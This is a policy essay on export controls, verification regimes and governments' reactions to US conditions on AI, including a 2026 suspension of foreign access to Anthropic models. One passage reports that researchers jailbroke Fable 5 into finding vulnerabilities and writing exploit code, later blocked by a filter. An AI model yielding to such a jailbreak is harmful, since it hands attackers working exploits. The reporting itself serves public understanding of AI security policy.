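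The main American objections were to inspection itself. Mahley argued that visits would rarely catch a cheat but could expose the secrets of American companies and biodefence programmes. His doubt about catching cheats has some merit, because a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can look much alike and a weapons programme can be small. His argument about secrets is weaker. Pearson and colleagues calculate that a country would have received at most seven random visits a year, while the US Food and Drug Administration alone carried out about 22,000 inspections.

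It is less clear that the protocol would have succeeded with American support. More than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states had backed the chairman's text as the basis for a final decision. In *Biological Weapons Breakdown*, Tucker reviews a history by Jez Littlewood, who worked for the talks' secretariat. Littlewood calls the United States "the principal cause" of the failure but adds that 28 states had asked for 87 changes, some of them contradictory. China, India, Iran, Pakistan and Russia had slowed the talks throughout, and Littlewood thinks they privately welcomed the American decision. Tucker believes these states could not have blocked the protocol if the United States had backed it, but this is hard to reconcile with the rule that every decision needed consensus.

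The American rejection therefore explains why the talks ended when they did. The export control dispute explains some of the delay, and it gave governments that disliked inspection for other reasons a respectable objection to raise. The dispute has continued since the talks ended. In 2022 members of the convention set up a new working group and put verification back on the agenda. CBW Events' *Some progress in clusters* (2026) describes the right to challenge refused exports as probably the hardest issue before the group. In August 2026 delegates agreed a paragraph on trade restrictions but left part of it open, and CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) notes that the group had only five working days left, in December, to finish.

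### Missiles

The Missile Technology Control Regime began in 1987 with seven members: the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Italy, Japan and West Germany. They agreed to restrain exports of missiles and drones able to carry 500 kg for at least 300 km, and of the parts and know-how needed to make them. The Soviet Union, China and India were not members. Like the other supplier groups, the regime works by consensus and has no means of monitoring or enforcement, according to a GAO study reported by the Arms Control Association.

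In this case, the wider agreement came directly out of the supplier group. Members of the regime drafted a code of conduct, then opened the talks to other states, and 93 countries joined the Hague Code of Conduct in November 2002. Members of the code promise restraint in developing and spreading ballistic missiles, describe their missile and space rocket programmes once a year, and announce launches in advance. They may invite observers to a launch site, but nobody has a right to inspect one. China, Iran, North Korea and Pakistan have not joined.

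Of the three agreements that governments concluded, the missile code was the weakest, although it grew most directly out of a supplier group. The supplier group's members never proposed to give up their own missiles, so there was no common ban for inspectors to check. The code also gave buyers little in return for restraint. A state that joined got advance notice of other countries' launches, but no promise of rocket technology for its own satellites.

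A country that criticises export controls can later join related agreements, as India did. In 1992 the United States imposed sanctions on India's space agency over a contract to buy Russian cryogenic rocket engines, which burn very cold liquid fuel. Russia then sold India some engines but withheld the technology, and India spent two decades developing its own. Indian governments had long called such controls discriminatory, but India joined the Hague Code and the missile regime in June 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement in December 2017 and the Australia Group in January 2018.

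American support was important, and India had already brought its export laws into line with the groups' rules. MP-IDSA's *Four Decades of the Australia Group* adds that members recognised the Indian chemical industry's part in maintaining controls. China's absence from all three groups also helped, because it could not veto India's membership as it had in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. By August 2026, India and Norway, both members of the Australia Group, were jointly leading the search for a compromise on refused exports in the biological weapons talks.

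At least some of India's objection, then, was to having no seat. But membership did not require India to admit inspectors, so its accession is weak evidence on whether sharing power over export rules makes states more open to inspection. India's record on chemical weapons is more informative. It ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1996, declared a stockpile, and had destroyed it under international inspection by 2009, nine years before the Australia Group let it in. India accepted inspectors under a treaty that banned the same weapons for everyone, while it remained outside a supplier group it resented and a nuclear treaty it considered unequal.

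### Air travel

In August 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began judging whether other governments supervised their airlines properly. According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessments (IASA) Program*, the agency assesses the country, not the airline. If a country fails, its airlines cannot add flights to the United States, and in the early years the FAA could ban airlines from the worst-performing countries altogether. The program sets conditions on access to a market rather than a technology, but the structure is similar. One powerful state decides who passes, and a well-run airline can suffer because its government is lax.

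The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation body, began with voluntary, confidential assessments in the mid-1990s. In 1998 its members gave it a mandate for compulsory audits, which it launched in January 1999, according to ICAO's *USOAP Background and Evolution*. Auditors examine how well a government oversees aviation. According to FlightGlobal, they give the government a report, return to see whether it has acted, and can publish the report if it has not. From 2005 to 2010 ICAO did about 40 audits a year, and every member state had to host at least one, according to ICAO's *Background*.

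The American assessments probably made ICAO's universal audits come sooner, partly by showing that many governments were failing to meet standards they had already accepted, but ICAO might have introduced the audits anyway. Occupational Health & Safety's *U.S. Aviation System Shines in ICAO Audit* (2008) says that ICAO created its programme at the urging of the United States. ICAO itself attributes the programme to widespread concern about safety oversight around the world, and other countries were also acting on that concern. By 1998, 35 European countries were pooling the results of their checks on foreign aircraft.

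Flight International reports that some states occasionally refused to recognise ICAO's right to audit them, on grounds of sovereignty. Several things kept this resentment from spreading. The FAA had applied ICAO's standards, not American ones, so a government that failed could not easily claim that the rules were foreign. Nearly every state already belonged to ICAO and had a vote there. Governments facing separate checks by the United States and Europe may well have preferred a single audit by a body they belonged to. The auditors were also examining licensing offices and accident investigation, which governments have less reason to keep secret than weapons laboratories.

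The United States went through the same audit in 2007. ICAO's auditors interviewed officials and visited government and industry sites to check compliance with about 9,500 standards. The country scored well above the world average of 56.

ICAO's audits gave governments a shared measure of safety, but the United States kept its own programme and continued to decide on access to its airports. In 2019 the FAA downgraded Malaysia's safety rating, and it did not restore the rating until 2022.

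### What separates the cases

| | Who set the conditions | Who was left out | Wider agreement | Inspections | Did the United States accept them at home? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | Australia Group | At first, most developing states and the Soviet bloc | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Yes | Yes |
| Biology | Australia Group | Most developing states, China and Russia | Draft protocol, abandoned in 2001 | Proposed, never adopted | No |
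| Missiles | Seven industrial democracies | The Soviet Union, China, India and most others | Hague Code, 2002 | No | None to accept |
| Air travel | United States | Airlines from countries that failed | Universal ICAO audits, 1999 | Yes | Yes |

Excluded states resented the conditions in all four cases, so resentment alone can't explain why only two ended with inspections. Comparing chemicals with biology is especially useful because both involved the same supplier group, the same complaint and many of the same governments.

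The last column fits the results better. Inspections came about where the United States was willing to receive them, even if grudgingly. Pearson and colleagues mention that the administration had to accept 28 conditions to get the chemical treaty through the Senate. This reasoning may be circular, because a government that wants an agreement will accept its inspections. American consent may therefore reflect whatever made the agreement possible, rather than being the cause. In biology, however, the United States refused first, and the talks collapsed within weeks.

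The two successes also had a common rule that applied to suppliers and buyers alike. Chemical inspectors could check a ban that covered everyone, and ICAO's auditors used standards that its members had written together. The biological convention also had a common rule, so having one is not enough. The difficulty of inspection probably contributed to the failure in the biological case, though Tucker notes that the first Bush administration called a biological treaty unverifiable while supporting a chemical treaty whose inspections could not give certainty either.

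Four cases are too few to settle the question, and applying them to AI is an inference. But if the pattern holds, an American refusal to let inspectors into data centres in Virginia is more likely to prevent a safety agreement than Malaysian or Brazilian anger at American chip licences. That anger could still use up years of negotiating time and give reluctant governments an excuse, as similar anger did in the biological talks. Suppliers broke or only half kept their pledge on chemicals with surprisingly little consequence, perhaps because the treaty offered its members security against chemical attack whether or not the Australia Group kept its word. If the main attraction of an AI agreement were access to American chips, a broken promise of access would do more damage.

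## How have partners and non-aligned states responded to conditions on AI?

Governments often criticise an American condition and comply with it in the same week, so their statements are a poor guide to whether they would join a safety agreement. What they buy and build is better evidence, because changing suppliers costs money. The agreements they join are the most direct evidence, though few of these yet include difficult obligations. American conditions on AI drew the strongest reactions in June 2026, when the United States cut off foreign access to two models.

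### The June 2026 cut-off

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, a leading American AI company, released two versions of its newest model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that use the company's models to find and fix security flaws in software.

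Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter legally imposed a licence requirement, not a flat ban. The Bureau of Industry and Security can send this kind of letter to a single company without publishing a rule.

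Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, but kept its older models available. HSF Kramer calls the episode the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect information on users' nationality, so a second cut-off might affect only foreigners.

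American institutions regained access first. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 of them, including their foreign employees, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

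In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it will give US officials early access to new models and their safeguards, warn them quickly about misuse, and set aside computing power for government research. It hopes this cooperation will be the start of a template for global coordination. But these commitments give no other government a right to test the models or keep using them, and Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* points out that the Commerce Department can still withdraw access when it sees fit.

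### Why the United States acted

The letter of 12 June did not explain the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) traces the warning to a researcher at Amazon, whose chief executive passed it on. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

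Anthropic then gave the same task to other models, and all of them could write the same demonstration, including several of its own weaker models and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, any dangerous capability that the cut-off denied foreigners was available elsewhere. The controls ended after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, which suggests that the jailbreak was a real concern and not just a pretext.

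Semafor reports that officials also worried about Mythos partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Fortune (2026) suggests that the order may have had less to do with foreign use than with Anthropic itself, which President Trump had called an "out-of-control Radical Left AI company". Anthropic was also in a legal dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models.

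These explanations are compatible, but they have different implications for a foreign government. A government can avoid a cut-off aimed at misuse by preventing misuse, but it can do nothing about a quarrel between Washington and its AI supplier. The more weight it gives to the quarrel as an explanation, the less it should rely on any American promise of access.

The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, rejects the popular description of the order as an anti-European "kill switch". It argues that Americans lost access to the models too, and that officials probably used the wrong tool for a contested safety decision because export control was the only legal power they had available. This account fits the events of 12 June better than those of 26 June, when the department restored American institutions' access to Mythos 5 while European institutions were left waiting.

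Reddie also doubts that the legal power is secure. Export law assumes that something crosses a border, but the weights of Mythos 5 never left the United States. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, has sued the government over its loss of access. If the courts decided that using a hosted model is not an export, allies would have less to fear from another letter, at least until Congress changed the law.

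### What allied governments did

The European Commission's official complaint was narrow. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, called the cyber risks a "shared challenge" and said that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners, but he did not dispute that a government might need to restrict a model that posed such risks (Bertuzzi 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*).

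Other politicians went much further. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, reports that Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) reports similar calls for independence from Gabriel Attal, of President Macron's party, and from the far-right leaders Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders. Some of the French critics were running for president, which gave them a reason to speak strongly, but the issue will probably outlast the election because so many parties agree on it.

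In *Dependence Day?* (2026), the French AI and Digital Council, an official advisory body, similarly called the order a significant further step towards making such cut-offs normal.

Britain asked the White House for an exemption from the order and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). In early June, after weeks of negotiation, Anthropic had offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, but the order blocked the offer within days. The Commission then opened talks with the White House because Anthropic could no longer decide whether to grant access.

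Axios reports that by early July an EU delegation was in the United States to plan a regular dialogue on frontier models, chips and cybersecurity. Regnier looked forward to more talks with Anthropic about Mythos but added that EU legislation was "not up for negotiation". Later that month the Commission published an action plan to improve Europe's ability to evaluate models and to set up more secure and regular ways to access them, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

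After losing access, these governments first asked for it back on firmer terms. A University of Surrey paper recommends that Britain negotiate guarantees of access with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. Buyers of nuclear fuel wanted similar guarantees in the 1980s but never got them from the Committee on Assurances of Supply.

Leaders of the G7, a group of large democracies, had lunch with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in France on 17 June. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, the leaders did not discuss the order and reached no conclusion. The summit included attempts to negotiate a "trusted partners" scheme for access to the most capable models. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) warns that such a scheme would increase fears in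 the countries it left out, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group did.

Working relations between specialists survived better. Within a week of the order, more than 100 American and allied cybersecurity experts called on the US government to lift it. The German Marshall Fund, a think tank that promotes transatlantic cooperation, judges that trust between the two sides' cyber agencies and experts stayed strong because they had conducted joint operations for years. Such specialists would probably help check compliance with an AI agreement, so their relations may matter more than a minister's anger.

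### Safety institutes outside the United States

Governments cannot agree on shared risk tests unless somebody outside the United States can run them. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government organisation that tests advanced models, is best placed to do so. It helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release in June.

In September, Anthropic did not give the institute its next model, Mythos 5.1, to test before release, although similar American organisations received it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time the company had left the institute out, and that British officials feared a wider protectionist shift. Anthropic had not confirmed its reasons, and the report gives no evidence of an order from the US government. OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra a week earlier, so not all American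 developers were excluding it.

Even so, the institute depends on the goodwill of companies that now have formal commitments to the US government and weaker ones to anyone else. Chatham House argues that cutting off foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence governments would need in a shared crisis. This harm can occur even without resentment, because a government that trusts the United States completely could still be unable to check a claim about a model its experts have never used.

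According to RUSI, the EU's AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and bring in independent experts. Developers are reluctant to give the office access because it is a regulator. The EU also probably has little power over a model that nobody offers in Europe, so another American cut-off could end both Europe's access to a model and the EU's right to inspect it.

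### Reactions to the Diffusion Rule

The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had already divided Europe, putting ten EU members in the top group and the other 17, including Poland, in the capped middle group with Switzerland, India and the Gulf states. European commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič objected on the day the rule came out, arguing that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. Like Regnier 17 months later, they complained mainly of unequal treatment among partners.

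The middle group kept buying American chips. India approved a national computing programme ten months before the rule, and most of the roughly 18,700 AI chips it announced for the programme in January 2025 were Nvidia's. Switzerland released a national language model, Apertus, in September 2025, but its developers trained it on a supercomputer with Nvidia chips. But the United States never enforced the caps, so these purchases don't show how buyers would have behaved once they reached one.

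The Gulf states had the most to gain from accepting conditions. G42, the Emirati company, said in 2023 that it was phasing out Chinese hardware to keep its American partners, well before the Commerce Department set its 2025 terms. The choice was costly, but G42 was rewarded with a large supply of Nvidia's best chips. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, still objects to how the United States sets the terms. He told Axios that trusted partners should take part in the process, so that countries apply similar standards "rather than having something that gets imposed".

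### Reactions to the November 2026 licences

The November rule affected Malaysia before the Commerce Department announced it. On 13 November, three days before the announcement, Teoh (2026) reported in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that about half of all financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stopped, according to banking executives. Malaysia had attracted nearly US$100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

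Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centres on 18 November that they should comply. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that Malaysia planned to notify 117 approved projects once the US government had officially communicated its requirements. Malaysia was also investigating claims that companies had re-exported chips.

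Two weeks later, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the lighter part of the rule. He agreed to it for American companies but rejected restrictions on investors from elsewhere, The Straits Times reports in *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026).

On the same day, Johari told parliament that Malaysia had asked the United States for the names of companies importing Nvidia's advanced chips. The authorities were struggling to enforce the controls because they had no proper customer records, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

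Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to send American AI chips out of or through the country, as The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips* (2025) reports. It notified the World Trade Organization of the licensing system in July 2026 (WTO, *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)*, 2026). A recipient has therefore built its own check, which supports the argument that conditional access creates skills and procedures an agreement could use. But Malaysia needs records held by the US Commerce Department to run that check. If the department shares them, officials in both countries will work from the same list of buyers, which would be a small step towards a shared registry.

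Singapore was more accommodating about inspection. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help American authorities check how companies there use advanced chips (Tham, 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). Wong said Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but would act against businesses that used the country to get round them. The offer had a precedent in June 2025, when officials from the Bureau of Industry and Security inspected goods and documents at Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, after the local police and customs had opened their own inquiry.

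Singapore had little reason to worry about most of the trade in Nvidia chips. Nvidia attributed 22 per cent of its global revenue to Singapore, but only about 1 per cent of the chips were in use there, because most of the rest went straight to other countries. Wong was more concerned about chips for local companies and data centres.

Singapore's ministries studied the rule and talked to affected companies and American officials, according to Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026). *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the country does not condone companies using their links to Singapore to break other countries' laws. On 17 November, the day after the announcement, the two governments agreed to work out practical arrangements for trusted users to keep their access.

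Singapore cooperated with an American inspection in 2025 and Malaysia had a permit law, but the United States still put both on its 2026 list. It may have had good reasons, since Johari's own account suggests that Malaysian enforcement was weak. But a state deciding whether to admit inspectors will notice that both countries faced new conditions despite cooperating. The arrangements now under discussion with Singapore could correct this impression if they give it easier access in return for its help.

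Brazil was an unexpected addition to the list. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) notes that the rule groups Brazil with four Asian hubs without explaining why. According to the newsletter, the most likely reason is TikTok's planned data centre, under construction at the port of Pecém in the north-east. Without an explanation, Brazil's government has to guess what would get it off the list, so it has little incentive to change anything.

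### Chinese suppliers and national programmes

Few buyers have found another source of advanced chips. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 of Huawei's AI chips. The minister's office withdrew the remarks about a day later, and the trade ministry said the project belonged to a private company. The government evidently thought that openly committing to Huawei would harm its relations with the United States too much.

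Switching to Chinese models is much easier, because anyone can download the weights of many of them. RUSI reports that Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and that Huawei markets DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America. Qwen is the most downloaded family on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. According to the German Marshall Fund, the best Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does, though they are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon.

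A state can run a downloaded Qwen model on Nvidia chips and so depend on both China and the United States. Singapore did this while offering to host American chip inspectors. Its choice of Qwen is therefore weak evidence of hostility to the United States, and Qwen's price and its quality in Asian languages may explain the choice just as well. But if more governments run public services on downloaded models, the United States will lose the quick leverage it used in June, and an agreement that relied on developers to monitor their users would cover less of the world.

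Many governments and regional groups have also backed models of their own. RUSI lists examples from Latin America, Southeast Asia, India and the Gulf, and mentions a plan by BAE Systems, Thales UK and other companies for Britain's first "fully sovereign" frontier model. Most of these projects started before June 2026, so the cut-off cannot have caused them. It cannot have caused the EU's largest programme either, because the Commission published its European Technological Sovereignty Package on 3 June, nine days before the Commerce Department's letter. One of the package's aims is to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years.

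Earlier American conduct may have contributed to these plans. Nolan mentions unexpected tariffs and the demand that Denmark hand over Greenland as reasons Europeans had begun to see their dependence as a weakness. The effect of conditions on AI is therefore hard to separate from that of a broader loss of trust. The cut-off probably strengthened political support for spending that governments had already planned.

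It is doubtful that the spending will bring independence. The package calls for €422 billion of public and private investment over ten years, but the Commission has not decided how to finance it. Only about 10 per cent of public cloud contracts would carry a strong requirement to use European suppliers. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who leads a campaign for European technology, called the package "very feeble". Nolan also cites an estimate by Epoch AI that the United States and China together control about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure. Models from the French company Mistral, the best-known European developer, lag behind American ones.

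Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that Europe should build smaller, more efficient models instead of trying to match the largest American ones. Smaller models would be cheaper and might meet the everyday needs of hospitals and ministries, but they would not replace Mythos 5 for finding software flaws, the use European cyber agencies had negotiated for.

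Some governments present restrictions as an opportunity. Malaysia's trade ministry said American limits on AI chips could encourage local innovation and help the country reach its target of 3,000 smart factories by 2030, according to Bernama's *Malaysia Can Strengthen Local Technology*. In the same statement, the ministry called AI chips critical for the data centres that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are building in Malaysia, which suggests it was looking for benefits in a policy it could not change.

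France and Germany have gone further in security software, where good substitutes exist. France's domestic intelligence agency announced in June that it was replacing the American company Palantir with the French company ChapsVision for analysing large amounts of data, and its German counterpart has also changed supplier. The German Marshall Fund expects this pattern to spread, with European systems used for national security data and American ones for ordinary business.

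Public opinion gives these governments some support. *How People Around the World View AI* (Pew Research Center, 2025) reports a survey of adults in 25 countries. In the median country, 37 per cent trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 53 per cent for the EU and 27 per cent for China. The survey took place a year before the cut-off, so trust in the United States may be lower now. It also covered trust in regulation, not supply, and a person can distrust American regulators but still expect an American company to honour a contract.

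### Which agreements they joined

In late June, while Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were still unavailable in Europe, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica. The American-led pact, launched in December 2025, aims to secure the supply of chips, critical minerals and other inputs for AI. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Israel were already members, and India had joined in February 2026. The new European members could easily have postponed signing if the cut-off had destroyed their willingness to make agreements with the United States.

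A.J. Bhadelia, an executive at the Canadian AI company Cohere, told Axios that governments would join Pax Silica and work with American technology where they could, and "build around what we can't". The earlier inequality predicts the same behaviour from a state that has a poor outside option and is trying to improve it.

Membership in Pax Silica is weak evidence of whether a state would accept a safety agreement. Members do not have to limit what they train or let international inspectors into their data centres. They expect more secure supplies and investment. European countries also have some bargaining power, partly because of Dutch chipmaking machines.

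Joining Pax Silica has not guaranteed supply either. Britain was a member when the White House refused it an exemption in June. Singapore was an original signatory, but the Commerce Department put it on the list of countries with a high risk of diversion five months after the cut-off. If this continues, states may come to see such pacts as useful for trade but worthless as protection, and so place less value on the access offered in a later safety agreement.

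The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026 was the closest thing to a safety agreement in this period. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries signed, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States and China did not sign. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

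In June, France was one of the countries angriest about losing access to Anthropic's models, but five months later it made safety promises alongside Anthropic in the Paris Call. French politicians had mostly blamed the American government and France's own dependence for the loss, not Anthropic. However, the Paris Call required little of its members, and the American government, which had imposed the cut-off, did not take part. The signatures are therefore weak evidence of whether France would accept an agreement whose benefits depended on the American government keeping its word.

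The UN process includes many more of the states that conditions affect. Its Global Dialogue on AI Governance was due to hold its first meeting in July, a week after Fable 5 returned. Chatham House expected American policy to affect the meeting, because most countries use some American technology and unpredictable American rules make it harder to cooperate on monitoring and sharing information. It also thought this unpredictability gave other countries an urgent reason to form coalitions, and that middle powers could use the dialogue to start one. The dialogue had not produced a framework by November, when Guterres asked for one.

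None of the governments quoted here said it would refuse a safety agreement because of American conditions. Mottley came closest to a general objection when she called at the Barbados summit for every country to set its own terms. Applied strictly, that principle would rule out international limits as well as American ones.

Sharaf's remarks point the other way. The Emirati official was asking for common standards that partners would help set, after his country had accepted some of the strictest American terms. Regnier also described the risks of models like Mythos as a problem for more than one jurisdiction. One-sided conditions seem to have made both more interested in shared rules, as they did Argentina and Brazil. But both asked for a say in who gets access, and neither offered to open data centres to an international inspectorate. A government could want that say and still refuse inspections.

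## Do the controls make an agreement with China more or less likely?

The American chip controls mainly target China, and a limit on training frontier models would achieve little without China's participation. China's government could resent the controls and still accept such a limit if it preferred the limit to racing. People who want an agreement disagree about whether the controls make that preference more likely.

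### Leverage and trust

Supporters of the controls argue that China will accept limits on AI only if racing looks worse than agreeing, and that a shortage of advanced chips makes racing look worse. If the United States lifted the controls before talks began, they argue, it would have less to trade for Chinese restraint. The United States first restricted these chips in October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. Supporters say this has already harmed relations with China, and that relaxing the rules now would not repair them.

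Critics reply that the United States already has plenty of leverage through its markets and alliances, but that the two governments have little trust in each other. They therefore think a measure that adds leverage but reduces trust makes a deal less likely. They also think that easing a hostile measure restores some trust, but leaves less than there would have been if the United States had never imposed it. Trust between the two countries has recovered before, but far too slowly for AI. Their armies fought each other in Korea in the early 1950s, and the United States did not approve permanent normal trade relations with China until 2000.

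Leverage also makes an agreement more likely only if the government that holds it wants to use it for one. Neither the Biden nor the Trump administration presented the controls as preparation for a joint limit on AI. A later president could still use them that way, if the leverage lasts.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject the goal of an agreement and would deny China the technology instead of negotiating. They expect China to sign and then cheat, because the law would hold American companies to a treaty while the Communist Party let Chinese ones ignore it. They also think verification is close to impossible, since the same model can do both harmless and harmful work with no change that an inspector could see. That is a good objection to rules about how people use AI, but a weaker one to limits on training, which inspectors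 could partly check by accounting for chips.

### Why a bigger lead can work against a deal

The leverage argument is about China's choice, but the United States has to agree too, and successful controls make racing more attractive to Washington. Suppose, using invented numbers, that winning the race is worth 10 and losing is worth 0, and that the danger of hurried development subtracts *c* from the value of racing for each country. If the United States wins with probability *w*, racing is worth 10*w* − *c* to the United States and 10(1 − *w*) − *c* to China. An agreement with equal limits is worth 4 to each.

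| Chance that the United States wins (*w*) | Cost of danger (*c*) | Value of racing to the United States | Value of racing to China | Who prefers equal limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 3 | 3 | Both |
| 80% | 2 | 6 | 0 | Only China |
| 80% | 5 | 3 | −3 | Both |

In the second row, the controls have worked as supporters hope. China would gladly sign an agreement on equal limits, but the United States would refuse because it would lose its lead. Both countries would still do better under an unequal agreement, worth 6.5 to the United States and 1.5 to China, than by racing. But a century of humiliation by technologically stronger powers is central to China's official history, so its leaders would find it hard to accept permanent second place and might be tempted to cheat if they did.

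In the third row, both countries think the race is more dangerous, and equal limits suit both again even though the American lead is just as large. This matches Nuti's account of the superpowers, who cooperated once each could devastate the other. If that account applies to AI, evidence that frontier models are dangerous could improve the chances of an agreement more than a change in chip policy would.

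### How much leverage is left

China still had a large shortage of advanced chips at the start of 2026. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, cite an estimate that the January rule would let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million H200s. That was more than twice the number of comparable chips Chinese factories were expected to make that year. The H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20, previously the best chip Nvidia could legally sell in China.

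Beijing did not take full advantage of the offer. Tang and Tran describe reports that it approved imports selectively, sometimes required buyers to also buy Chinese chips under a "70:30" ratio, and told companies to avoid foreign chips unless they strictly needed them. They think China may use H200s temporarily while its own production grows. In effect, the government accepted a worse shortage so that the United States would have less to threaten it with later.

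Chinese companies still wanted American chips in November, when the Commerce Department acted to stop them from renting large amounts of computing power abroad. They would have had little reason to rent it if Chinese chips had met their needs.

The leverage is probably shrinking, but nobody knows how fast. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the American advantage in chips and related technology has a half-life of five to ten years, which would mean it shrinks by about 7 to 13 per cent a year. These estimates deserve caution, partly because Dodge and Hochberg acknowledge that Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the section that cites them. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that developers such as DeepSeek have found ways to get more out of weaker hardware. It says the controls do limit Chinese companies' computing power but are unlikely to stop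 them from developing advanced AI.

Tang and Tran argue that closer monitoring of customers and chips gives a country more reason to rely on its own hardware, which shortens the period in which American controls have much force. A supplier that makes such monitoring a condition of access may therefore have to choose between more leverage and more detailed inspection data.

China has leverage of its own. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* reports that by May 2025 China had retaliated against American controls by banning exports of some critical minerals and rare earth products, which threatened production at electric car makers and other companies.

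Leverage also works only if the country under pressure recognises it. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared Beijing was pulling ahead, and agreed that further curbs would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. State media have reasons to sound confident, so Chinese leaders may not share this view. If they do, a chip shortage will not persuade them that they are losing.

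### The H20 dispute

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China to comply with earlier American controls. The United States banned its export in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain suspected security risks in the H20. It cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia already had the technology to track its chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or kill switches.

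No public evidence shows that the H20 had either feature. Tang and Tran report that in early 2026 Nvidia's location software appeared to work only on Blackwell chips, a newer generation, and that Nvidia said it could not use the software to disable a chip. But the American proposals had given the regulator a reason to question Nvidia before any law required tracking. The tracking requirement that Nvidia announced in November 2026 is public and involves no shut-off switch, but it may have made the regulator's suspicion look reasonable in Beijing.

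The episode is an imperfect measure of distrust, because the regulator's questions also served China's industrial policy. Officials who wanted companies to buy Chinese chips had a reason to raise doubts about American ones, whether or not they shared those doubts.

Chinese scholars have raised a broader objection. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) argues that location checks would bring even research institutions in Europe and Asia within reach of American regulators. It warns that inspections could turn a foreign data centre into a kind of American "enclave". It also sees the looser H200 rule as a cheaper way to compete, since caps on volume and performance could keep foreign rivals permanently behind. This counts against the claim that easing controls restores trust, at least when the easing comes with so many conditions.

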